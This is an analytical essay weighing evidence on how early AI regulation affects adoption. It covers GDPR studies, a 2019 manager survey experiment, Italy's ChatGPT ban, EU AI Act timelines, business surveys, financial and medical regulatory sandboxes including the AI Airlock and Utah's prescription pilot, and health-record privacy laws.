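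Consent is also weak evidence of trust. In a small experiment, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that people were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to accept tracking when the first page of a consent notice had no button for refusing. Moving the button off the first page cannot have made the websites more trustworthy. The telecommunications experiment is more convincing because customers distinguished between uses of their data, but it did not test whether they trusted the company for good reasons.

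### How far the GDPR resembles AI law

The GDPR and the AI Act both apply to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, impose costs that weigh most on small firms, and allow large fines. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, it is 7% for banned practices and 3% for most other violations.

But the GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, while most of the AI Act's costly duties fall on a limited set of high-risk uses. The GDPR also affected advertising based on personal data, which paid for many free apps. A firm that sells scan-reading software to hospitals does not depend on advertising, so the fall in app launches is a poor guide to how it will respond to the AI Act.

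The GDPR was not an early rule in most senses. The EU had regulated data protection since 1995, and online tracking was already a large, mature business when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Its effects show what a broad law does to an established industry, which may have more to lose from new rules than a new one but also more money to spend on compliance.

The biggest difference between the two kinds of law is that the GDPR restricts what a firm may do with data but does not require evidence that the firm's product works. A hospital buying AI software, for example, does not learn from the firm's GDPR compliance how many tumours the software misses. The GDPR studies therefore reasonably test the critics' claim that rules discourage investment and entry, but they hardly test the defenders' claim that rules build trust by helping buyers find good products.

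### What managers planned to do

Lee, Larsen, Webb and Cuéllar tested the effect of AI rules more directly in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), an experiment on 1,245 American managers. The managers, surveyed in August 2019, worked in health care, transport or retail at businesses with at least 50 employees. They all first read that early users of AI had begun to benefit from it. The control group then read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. Four other groups read about a law or a regulator instead.

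The managers then gave the number of business processes in which they would adopt AI the following year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4.

| What managers read about | Change in planned uses of AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| A general AI law, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act | Down by 0.55, or about 16% |
| The agency that regulates their industry | A smaller fall, which could be due to chance |
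| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | A slightly larger fall than for the general AI law |
| California's new privacy law | A fall, but clear only after full adjustment for other differences |

Critics of regulation can fairly cite the first row. The proposed law would mainly have required firms to disclose how they built their AI systems and what effects the systems had, yet managers scaled back their plans after just reading about it. The effect was clearest at firms with less than $10 million in revenue. Most of these firms would probably have been exempt, because the bill was aimed at firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million consumers. If their managers would really have cut back, that is a chilling effect, and a clear statement of who was exempt might have prevented much of it.

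The third row weakens the critics' case, however. Reminding managers of existing law, which applies to AI whether or not a legislature passes a new one, discouraged them at least as much as the new bill did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a country without an AI law would see more adoption once its managers had thought about the lawsuits they already risk. Lee and colleagues suspect that managers were unsure how existing law applies to AI.

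The agency texts differed in more than scope, so the second row does not prove that specialised rules deter less than general ones. Managers in health care read that the FDA would examine AI products before sale, while managers in transport read that their agency wanted to remove unnecessary barriers and avoid rules that could stifle innovation. A promise of light regulation should deter less than a general law, whichever body makes the promise. In the results for each industry, information about regulation reduced planned adoption in health care and retail but not in transport.

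Reading about regulation did not clearly change how much managers would spend on AI, but it did change how they divided the money. Those who read about the general law gave about three percentage points more of the budget to planning their AI strategy, up from an average of around 15%, and less to training staff and buying software. Some of this shift could be useful if better planning helps firms avoid bad tools, but a hospital that trains fewer people may also misuse the tools it buys.

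The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), still finds that information about regulation reduced managers' plans to adopt AI. It gives more prominence to the finding that managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency. In Brookings' summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers say that this trade-off was stronger in smaller firms and that they measured intentions, not behaviour.

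Those intentions date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when many managers had never used a general-purpose AI system. A manager whose staff already use one every day may be much harder to deter. The texts also described the law's demands on the managers' own firms, not on their suppliers. Testing the lemons argument would have meant telling some managers that every product on offer had passed an independent check, and then asking whether they would buy one.

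### Two sudden interventions

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the GDPR. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

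The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first version of their study, the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Internet searches and traffic showed that Italians were turning to tools to get around the block.

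A later version, with more than 36,000 programmers, reached quite a different result. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early ChatGPT made many mistakes, and beginners may have been worse at spotting them. By this measure, the ban seems to have stopped some harmful use along with some useful use, as would be expected of a blunt restriction. The main result changed so much between versions that there is reason not to rely on either for an exact figure.

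Investors seem to have expected the ban to cause losses. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies with more to gain from generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in companies with less to gain. That gap is surprisingly large for a restriction that ended within a month and that workers could evade. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that other restrictions would follow.

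This is weak evidence about the effects of a designed rule such as the AI Act, and better evidence about the harm a sudden ban can do. Firms had no time to prepare for the ban, users could get around it, and it ended before anyone could see whether the new safeguards brought in cautious users.

AI firms in the United States, which has no general AI law, faced unexpected government intervention in June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that month, which set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to leading models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial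 release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

A business that had built a service on one of the withdrawn models lost access to the model for 19 days, and could not have predicted this from American AI law. The episode supports the view that predictability matters separately from strictness, because the formal rules were about as light as they could be. It also shows that a country can't be classed as lightly regulated just because its legislature hasn't acted. The Italian authority published the conditions for ending its ban. The Trump administration, however, was still refusing in November to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

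Nobody can yet say how much the withdrawal reduced adoption. Some customers may have switched to another supplier within a day, and others may have postponed projects. A firm deciding whether to wait, as in the investment example, would now have to consider sudden withdrawals as well as future laws.

### The AI Act so far

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. An amendment changed the timetable in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

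| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of people | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
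| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so any effect of them that researchers have measured so far must be an anticipation effect, which could be positive or negative. The GDPR's history suggests that the larger response may come only when the duties apply. Finding no fall in investment by the end of 2026 would therefore not show that the Act is harmless.

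The amendment also makes it harder to study how firms prepare for a law before it applies. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Firms that had finished preparing had paid for the work 16 months early, while those that had ignored the deadline lost nothing. Sensible firms may therefore prepare later next time, and a researcher who compares firms before and after December 2027 will not know which start date each firm had expected.

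In 2022 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft law. About a third thought their own systems would count as high-risk, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of all AI systems to fall into that category. Around 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. The start-ups may have had reason to exaggerate while legislators were still negotiating, and those considering giving up AI or leaving may not have done so. But if many were wrong about their risk category, clearer guidance could have reassured them without weakening the law.

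Delayed product launches are firmer evidence, because anyone can check the dates. Several well-known AI products reached the EU late.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal issue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023, US and UK | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023, US | March 2025, text only | Data protection |
| Apple's AI features for the iPhone | October 2024, US | Spring 2025 | Competition law for large digital platforms |

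Europeans waited for these products, in one case for a year and a half. But the legal issues arose from the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, not from the AI Act. A critic can reasonably reply that firms face all these laws at once and that each new one adds to the burden, but repealing the AI Act would not have removed the obstacle in any of the three cases.

It is also hard to say how much harm the delays did. Europeans who could not use Bard could use ChatGPT, except during those four weeks in Italy. Google made changes to satisfy the Irish data protection regulator, so some users may have received a better product. Companies sometimes stagger launches for commercial reasons, such as translation or a shortage of computing capacity, and a company that wants a law changed can benefit from blaming it for a delay. A proper study would need to count all products, including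 those that reached Europe on the first day, because delayed launches attract most of the attention.

AI adoption in the EU has grown quickly under the AI Act. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 8% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In Britain, which has no general AI law, CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026) cites official figures showing a rise from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026 among businesses of the same size. These figures can't show whether EU adoption would have grown faster without the Act, because AI itself improved so much over the same years.

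AI adoption varies far more within the EU than any plausible effect of the law could explain. In 2025, 42% of businesses in Denmark used AI, compared with about 5% in Romania, though both countries are under the same AI Act. Wealth, digital skills and the mix of industries must explain most of that gap, and they could just as easily explain a gap between an EU country and one outside it.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

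France and the United Kingdom look like a natural test because they have similar populations and incomes but only France is subject to the AI Act. Microsoft estimated that 44% of working-age people in France and 39% in the United Kingdom used generative AI in the second half of 2025. A defender of the Act could say that regulation made the French more confident.

The five-point gap is far too small to support this. Suppose that, without any AI law, AI use would vary between countries with a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between two countries picked at random would then have a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or about 11 points, and roughly two pairs in three would differ by at least five points. With only one country on each side, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of other differences between France and Britain.

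EU rules also affect Britain, which weakens the comparison with France. British firms that sell AI in the EU must comply with the Act, and Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Most French and British users rely on the same few American chatbots, whose developers may change them worldwide to satisfy European rules. Comparing changes over time would help account for lasting differences such as language and education, but would not solve these problems.

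The ranking of countries by AI use depends on the measure. Microsoft put use in the United States at 28% of working-age people, well behind Britain. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, puts the United States ahead, with 43% of American workers and about 36% of British workers using generative AI in early 2026. The two sources cover different groups and use different methods, but a change of measure that reverses the order of two countries could easily obscure the effect of a law.

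Comparing American states seems better, because there are 50 of them. But even if people in states with AI laws search for AI tools more often, that doesn't show that the laws increased trust. An invented example shows how the same pattern could arise if the laws had no effect.

| Type of state | States with an AI law | States without one | Search interest, with or without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
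| Large technology industry | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| Small technology industry | 8 | 32 | 50 |

Average search interest is 65 in the 16 states with a law and about 52 in the 34 states without one. The 13-point gap could arise only because states with a large technology industry are more likely both to pass such laws and to search for AI. Legislators might also pass these laws because their constituents are already using AI. A researcher could reduce the first problem by comparing similar states, and the second by checking whether interest was already rising before each law.

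Search interest is a poor measure of adoption. People search for a chatbot when they read about it in the news, and regular users open the app without searching. The number of AI laws is also a poor measure of the regulation that affects adoption, because a law against faked election videos has little to do with whether a hospital buys scan-reading software. Some laws also take effect long after they pass. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed it in 2025, before its main duties had begun.

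### What businesses say is stopping them

Surveys of businesses avoid these problems by asking directly what holds back adoption. The British government's second survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), covered 3,503 businesses, interviewed between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% were using AI, up from 16% a year earlier. The largest barrier was a lack of skills or understanding, cited by 67% of businesses using AI and 78% of those planning to use it. Among businesses not using AI, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return.

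The first survey, the UK government's *AI Adoption Research* from 2025, shows how regulation compared with other barriers to adoption. It asked businesses which factors had prevented them from adopting AI, and then how significant each one was. Multiplying the two results for each barrier gives a rough estimate of how many businesses it seriously affected.

| Barrier | Businesses that named it | Of these, share calling it significant | Businesses seriously affected |
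|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Projects too complex | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear or uncertain regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |
| Complex or missing data | 21% | 70% | 15% |

Regulation ranks roughly joint fourth among the barriers to using AI, well behind having no use for it and lacking skills. On these figures, removing all doubt about regulation would help at most about a fifth of businesses, and many of those would still face other barriers.

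But that average may understate how much regulation matters, because a building firm that sees no use for AI has no reason to find out what the law says. Among businesses that were planning to adopt AI, 43% named unclear regulation as a barrier. A change in the rules could most easily affect these firms' decisions. The barrier they named most often was still limited skills, at 68%.

The survey question also let businesses complain that regulation was unclear or uncertain, which is different from calling it too strict. One retailer complained that Britain had hardly any AI regulation. An architecture practice wanted to know who would be liable if AI introduced a mistake into a building's design. A new rule could help both businesses if it settled these questions. The survey therefore fits the third view better than the critics' view, but it can't show how British firms would react to a strict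 and clear law, because they have never had one.

Self-reported barriers also have limits as evidence. Managers may find it easier to blame the rules than to admit they don't understand the technology, and a firm that has never tried to install AI cannot know which obstacle it would meet first. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. The Next Web reports that 41% of businesses in an ONS survey faced no barriers, whereas only 3% in the government's 2025 survey said that nothing was technically hindering them.

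Official advice has not yet removed the confusion. In the *UK business data survey 2026*, produced for Britain's technology department (DSIT), 53% of businesses using AI were aware of guidance from regulators, but only 19% found it clear.

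## What regulatory sandboxes have achieved

General guidance leaves many firms unsure how the rules apply to them. In a regulatory sandbox, they can ask officials directly while they test a product. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, set up the first one in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Firms in the British sandbox found it easier to raise money, but there is much less evidence on whether their customers were better off.

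### From application to exit

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, describe how the FCA's programme worked in its early years:

1. A firm applied for one of two six-month test periods a year, with a plan for its test.
2. The FCA selected firms that offered a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and needed its help.
3. A case officer helped each firm design its test and complete its paperwork. The firm had to protect its customers and have a way to compensate them if something went wrong.
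4. The firm received a restricted authorisation, offered the product to a limited number of customers and reported regularly to the FCA.
5. After six months the firm submitted a final report and left. It could then apply for full permission, agree with the FCA that it needed none, or change its business.

The FCA accepted 118 firms into its regulatory sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Most were start-ups in areas such as payments, lending and insurance, though a few belonged to large banks.

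### What happened to funding

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the main study of the programme, found that firms that entered the sandbox raised 15% more capital afterwards than they otherwise would have, and were 50% more likely to raise any capital. Entry also significantly increased their chances of survival and how much they patented.

Cornelli and colleagues compare firms that entered the sandbox at different times. Comparing them with rejected applicants would be misleading, because the FCA had tried to pick the better firms. A firm that entered in July 2018, for example, can serve as a comparison during 2017 for one that entered in November 2016. Both eventually passed the FCA's selection, and a boom in financial technology would help both. If the earlier firm's funding rises in 2017 and the later firm's does not, the sandbox is a plausible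 cause.

This difference-in-differences comparison could still mislead if the FCA had admitted firms just as they were about to grow quickly. Cornelli and colleagues found little sign of this in the 2020 version of the study, which followed 56 firms. Firms in the five groups were broadly similar, and funding had not been growing faster at those about to enter. The researchers also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and again found a rise of about 15%.

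The 50% figure is easier to interpret than the 15%. In an average quarter, 6.1% of firms raised money, and entering the sandbox increased that share by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. The smaller rise in total funding is more likely to come from how Cornelli and colleagues measured it than from the average deal shrinking by almost a quarter, which the two figures would otherwise imply. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount. On that scale, going from nothing to $1 million is an increase of 0.7 if amounts are in millions of dollars and 13.8 if they are in dollars. Because the estimate depends on the unit, the result is good evidence that funding rose, but not of exactly how much.

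### Why investors responded

Cornelli and colleagues propose two explanations. Investors may have taken selection by the FCA as evidence of a firm's quality that they otherwise lacked. The case officer's help may also have reduced firms' regulatory costs and their uncertainty about what the rules required.

Several results fit the idea that investors learned about firms from their entry into the sandbox. Funding rose mainly at young and small firms, which investors find hardest to judge. The effect was about twice as large for venture capital as for other kinds of deal. After entry, firms attracted about 30% more new investors per deal, and a larger share of them came from the United States, where investors probably know less about British start-ups.

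The evidence that the sandbox lowered regulatory costs is that firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, presumably because such people needed less help from a case officer. But investors may have trusted them more from the start, which would have made the FCA's endorsement less valuable to them. Publicity is a third possible explanation, and these comparisons cannot fully rule it out, because young firms also gain most from being noticed.

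The effect on investment was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and faded after about two years. Since a test lasted six months, investors were putting in money before they could know the results. They seem to have responded to the FCA's choice of the firm more than to any proof that its product worked. A hospital that treated entry to an AI sandbox as a seal of quality would also be relying on the regulator's choice of the firm.

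### Better firms or better prospects

Hellmann and colleagues tried to separate the effect of being selected from the effect of taking part. They matched each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same year and in the same industry. They had company accounts for 46 pairs and fundraising records for 38. If sandbox firms do better than their matches both before and after entry, the sandbox attracts or selects stronger firms. If they improve after entry, taking part may have helped.

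| | Matched firms | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of raising capital in a quarter | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Average number of employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Average assets | £4.4 million | £2.2 million | £3.6 million |

Sandbox firms had more employees than the firms they were matched with and raised money more often, although they did not have significantly more assets. After adjusting for age, industry and other differences, Hellmann and colleagues found no significant improvement in size or fundraising after firms entered the sandbox. They conclude that the sandbox mattered more for screening firms than for speeding their growth. They cannot tell whether the FCA chose the better applicants or better firms were keener to apply.

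The samples are too small to show that this result contradicts the other study. Hellmann and colleagues estimated that firms' chance of raising money fell by 1.4 percentage points after they entered the sandbox, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range. The two teams also used different data and adjusted for firms' characteristics in different ways. When Hellmann and colleagues compared sandbox firms only with each other, they found that the number of employees rose by nearly half after entry, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

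Based on these studies, sandbox firms were probably stronger than average before they entered. Entry probably also helped them raise money for a while, but the evidence for that comes mostly from one study of 56 firms.

### What funding cannot show

Investors profit from a product that sells, whether or not it is good for customers. A lending app could raise a lot of money and then trap its users in debt. Longer survival does not prove that a firm's product is good for customers either, because extra funding can keep a firm with a poor product in business. Cornelli and colleagues say the sandbox was too new for them to assess its effects on consumers or financial stability.

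Funding is also a weak guide to adoption. Deloitte (2018) surveyed current and former participants, who broadly supported the programme but had trouble finding clients to test their products on. The FCA's endorsement evidently attracted investors more readily than customers.

The money that sandbox firms raised might also have otherwise gone to equally good start-ups outside the sandbox. Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried in 2018 that regulators who run sandboxes could become gatekeepers and slow innovation. Cornelli and colleagues note that the deals of the sandbox firms they studied were tiny compared with the £3.8 billion of venture capital invested in Britain in 2016. Sandbox firms are therefore unlikely to have used up the supply of money, but investors could still have passed over their closest rivals.

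Hellmann and colleagues found gains for firms outside the sandbox. When one more firm in an industry entered the sandbox, the number of fast-growing start-ups founded in that industry was roughly 10% higher two quarters later, and the number of outside firms raising money was about 4% higher after a year. There was no such pattern before entry, which counts against the possibility that sandbox firms were simply joining industries that were already growing. But most of the other quarters showed no clear increase, and the data covered only about 20 industries, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

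Firms outside a sandbox may be able to copy what a firm inside it works out with the regulator. For example, the first regulated crowdfunding platform in Britain agreed with the FCA that investors could show they understood the risks by taking short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same approach. A sandbox can therefore clarify the rules for a whole industry, as long as other firms find out what the regulator accepted.

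### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires each EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one it shares with others. An amendment in July 2026 moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A firm that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the test, though it remains liable for any harm it causes. It can also use the records from the sandbox as evidence that it complies with the Act.

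Spain started its pilot early, selecting 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and using the experience to publish guides to complying with the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the firms were only practising compliance. The pilot could show which requirements were confusing, but not whether relaxing them would lead to more or better products.

### The AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, in 2024. It chose five products for the pilot, but one firm withdrew. Seven more took part in the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, so 11 products have completed the sandbox. A third phase opened on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA, and will focus on monitoring devices after sale.

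Unlike the FCA's programme, the Airlock does not let firms sell unapproved products. Citeline's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA's AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer* describes it as "not a route to market". Even its "real-world" tests use old or artificial data and do not affect patients' care. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* shows that the firms ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, so the findings are not independent evidence of quality.

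Sandboxes are still useful to regulators. TORTUS, which listens to medical appointments and writes the notes, took part in the MHRA's AI Airlock. A note-taker needs less evidence than a product that influences diagnosis, so it matters whether the software stays within its stated purpose, and a disclaimer cannot ensure that it does. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found that about 39% of notes contained material outside that purpose when the software had no active safeguards, and 20% did when it had them.

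TORTUS also tested a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the system. It worked well in artificial tests but made no significant difference under realistic conditions, because ordinary users were not trying to manipulate the system. A developer could easily pass the artificial tests without making the product safer in everyday use. Workshop participants also noted that doctors may check the notes less carefully once the software has proved reliable, as some users do in Bashir and colleagues' model.

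Another firm, Numan, makes an AI system that supports people who are losing weight. Participants in its workshop concluded that features which each seem harmless, such as remembering a user's history and tailoring advice to a condition, can together turn a wellness app into a medical device. A firm that adds these features one at a time may not notice when its app becomes a medical device.

The MHRA drew 31 recommendations from the second phase, including calls for guidance on when software counts as a medical device and on which updates a developer may make without another review. An independent evaluation found that participants valued the open discussions but thought the test period was too short and the paperwork too heavy. They most consistently asked the MHRA to turn the lessons into clear guidance for everyone. Neither of the Airlock's reports counts as formal guidance, and until the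 MHRA issues it, 11 firms will have had help that their competitors have not.

### Utah's exemptions

Utah has gone further by letting firms use AI on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in July 2024, signs "regulatory mitigation" agreements that adjust how state rules apply to a firm. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two early agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers and one for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

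The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The agreement dates from January 2026 and lasts 12 months. The AI can renew only drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for up to 90 days, and it cannot renew controlled drugs. Doctronic limited the pilot to 191 common medicines, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

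A sandbox run by one regulator cannot remove uncertainty about what another will do. State and federal laws do not normally allow AI to handle prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its restrictions and that the FDA signalled it would not intervene. Utah cannot waive federal law, so Doctronic's AI prescription service still depends on the FDA not changing its position.

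After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the AI and a supervising clinician disagreed, the company rated the risk as moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience and support in several languages.

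These results provide little evidence about how AI performs alone, because a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal at that stage. An absence of serious incidents is also weak evidence of safety unless there were many renewals. If 500 renewals led to no serious incidents, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170. Some harms may also go unreported, since a patient who should have stopped taking a drug might not connect a later illness with the renewal.

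Many doctors were not reassured. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the pilot. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), and *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it wanted the pilot halted. Drug Topics (2026) quotes one practical objection, that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood-pressure drug. In May the state considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

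Utah expanded the programme in October instead of ending it. The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and outside evaluators will take part (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Their involvement may do more to win over doctors than the state's original agreement did.

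Other states are trying similar schemes. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, allows sandbox tests of up to 36 months. A longer test leaves more time to detect rare or delayed harms, but it also exposes more people to them.

### Which view sandboxes support

Sandboxes can relax rules, endorse firms and explain the law, often all at once. Critics of early regulation can therefore attribute the success of sandboxes to lighter rules, defenders to official approval, and people who care most about legal clarity to guidance from case officers.

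The regulator's approval and clarity about the law explain the evidence from finance better than lighter rules do. Investors responded soon after the FCA selected a firm, and firms whose chief executives knew the law gained less from the sandbox. Neither study measured the separate effect of the lighter requirements. A critic could fairly reply that start-ups need official guidance only because financial regulation is so complicated, and that simpler rules would help every firm, including those the FCA rejected.

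The AI Airlock gives some evidence that clarity matters in its own right. It offered firms no early route to market, yet 51 applied for the seven places in its second phase, and three-quarters of them were small or very small businesses. They may have hoped to impress investors as well as to get answers. Unlike the Airlock, Utah offered an exemption, but its medical board's objections suggest that permission to use a tool does not by itself give doctors a reason to trust it.

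To separate these effects, a regulator could give advice to all suitable applicants and choose by lottery which of them also receive an exemption. It would then compare how many customers each group gained and how often each group's products failed. With only a few firms, such a trial could detect only very large differences, so several regulators would probably have to run it together.

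## How doctors, hospitals and lawyers take up new technology

Doctors and lawyers mostly use technology on other people's behalf. If AI misses a tumour or invents a court judgment, the patient or client suffers most of the harm. But the professional may also face a lawsuit or lose a licence under rules much older than AI.

Professionals are a separate test of what early AI rules do. They already work under an ex ante rule, licensing, and an ex post one, malpractice law, though licensing covers the person using a tool, not the tool itself. Because they are accountable for their mistakes, they might refuse any tool that no regulator has approved, as defenders of early rules would expect. Or approval may matter less to them, because they know enough to check the tool's work. In the largest survey experiment, a clinician's presence reassured patients more than FDA approval did, which suggests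 that patients value that check.

### Privacy laws and electronic health records

Two studies of American health records appear to disagree about whether privacy rules slow hospitals' adoption of new technology. By 2002, about half the states had laws that stopped hospitals from disclosing patients' information without permission. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2008), Miller and Tucker examined how these laws affected the spread of electronic records among 2,910 hospitals up to 2005.

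Hospitals in states with privacy laws were, if anything, slightly more likely to have electronic records, even after adjustment for differences such as hospital size. But those states may have had well-organised patients who pushed for both privacy laws and modern hospitals. Miller and Tucker therefore looked only at differences in law that they could predict from how much residents valued privacy. They measured this by how many people had joined a national do-not-call list for telemarketing, and by states' resistance to federal identity-card standards. By this estimate, privacy laws reduced adoption by 24%. INFORMS's *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* gives the same figure for the version published in 2009.

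The likely reason is that electronic records are more useful when hospitals can exchange them. Miller and Tucker found that in states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption made its neighbours about 7% more likely to adopt, but they found no such effect in states with a law.

The 24% figure is uncertain. In the 2008 draft, the main estimate passes only a lenient test of statistical significance, and the text also gives the fall as 27%. Miller and Tucker checked their method on software that monitors patients in intensive care, whose data hospitals hardly ever share, and found no clear effect of privacy laws. That estimate is also imprecise, and the check can't rule out that patients may object to electronic records regardless of the law in places where many people guard their privacy, because those patients would have no reason to object to a heart monitor.

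*The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) examines health information exchanges, which let otherwise unconnected hospitals and clinics share patients' records. The study used half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009 on whether each local health care market had an exchange planned or running (Simmons, 2016, *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*).

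| State law | Change in exchanges |
|---|---|
| Privacy rules, no incentives | Fewer planned or running |
| Incentives, no privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Incentives and privacy rules, but no consent requirement | No net increase |
| Incentives and a requirement for patients' consent | Markets 11% more likely to have one running |

Both studies found that privacy rules on their own slowed adoption. They seem to conflict only because Adjerid and colleagues also looked at states that offered incentives, usually funding. Funding can cover the cost of asking patients for permission, and permission removes a reason to object to the exchange. Exchanges in states with both privacy rules and incentives also reported fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns.

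The second row of the table is the best evidence here for early rules. If cost had been the only obstacle, incentives should have worked without a consent rule. But states chose their own laws, and those that passed both may have been more determined to get an exchange running. An exchange may also have few users even if it is running.

In 2009 Congress offered hospitals money for using electronic records, set later penalties for those that did not, and tightened federal privacy rules in the same law. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the money with those that were not. The yearly increase in adoption went from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the others. The increase therefore grew by about 8 points more among eligible hospitals. Because the privacy rules covered both groups, that difference reflects the payments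 and penalties. Stricter privacy rules did not prevent rapid adoption once hospitals had a financial reason to adopt.

### AI that reached doctors without approval

Doctors have taken up AI without such a push from government. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked American doctors in January and February which of 17 uses of AI they had brought into their practice.

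| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what AI their practice offers | Not asked | 18% | 9% |
| No reported use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The association's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure as well as those who reported a use, so 72% is the better measure of adoption. The list of uses grew from 15 to 17 after 2024, and the 2026 results include some incomplete responses, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 24-point rise.

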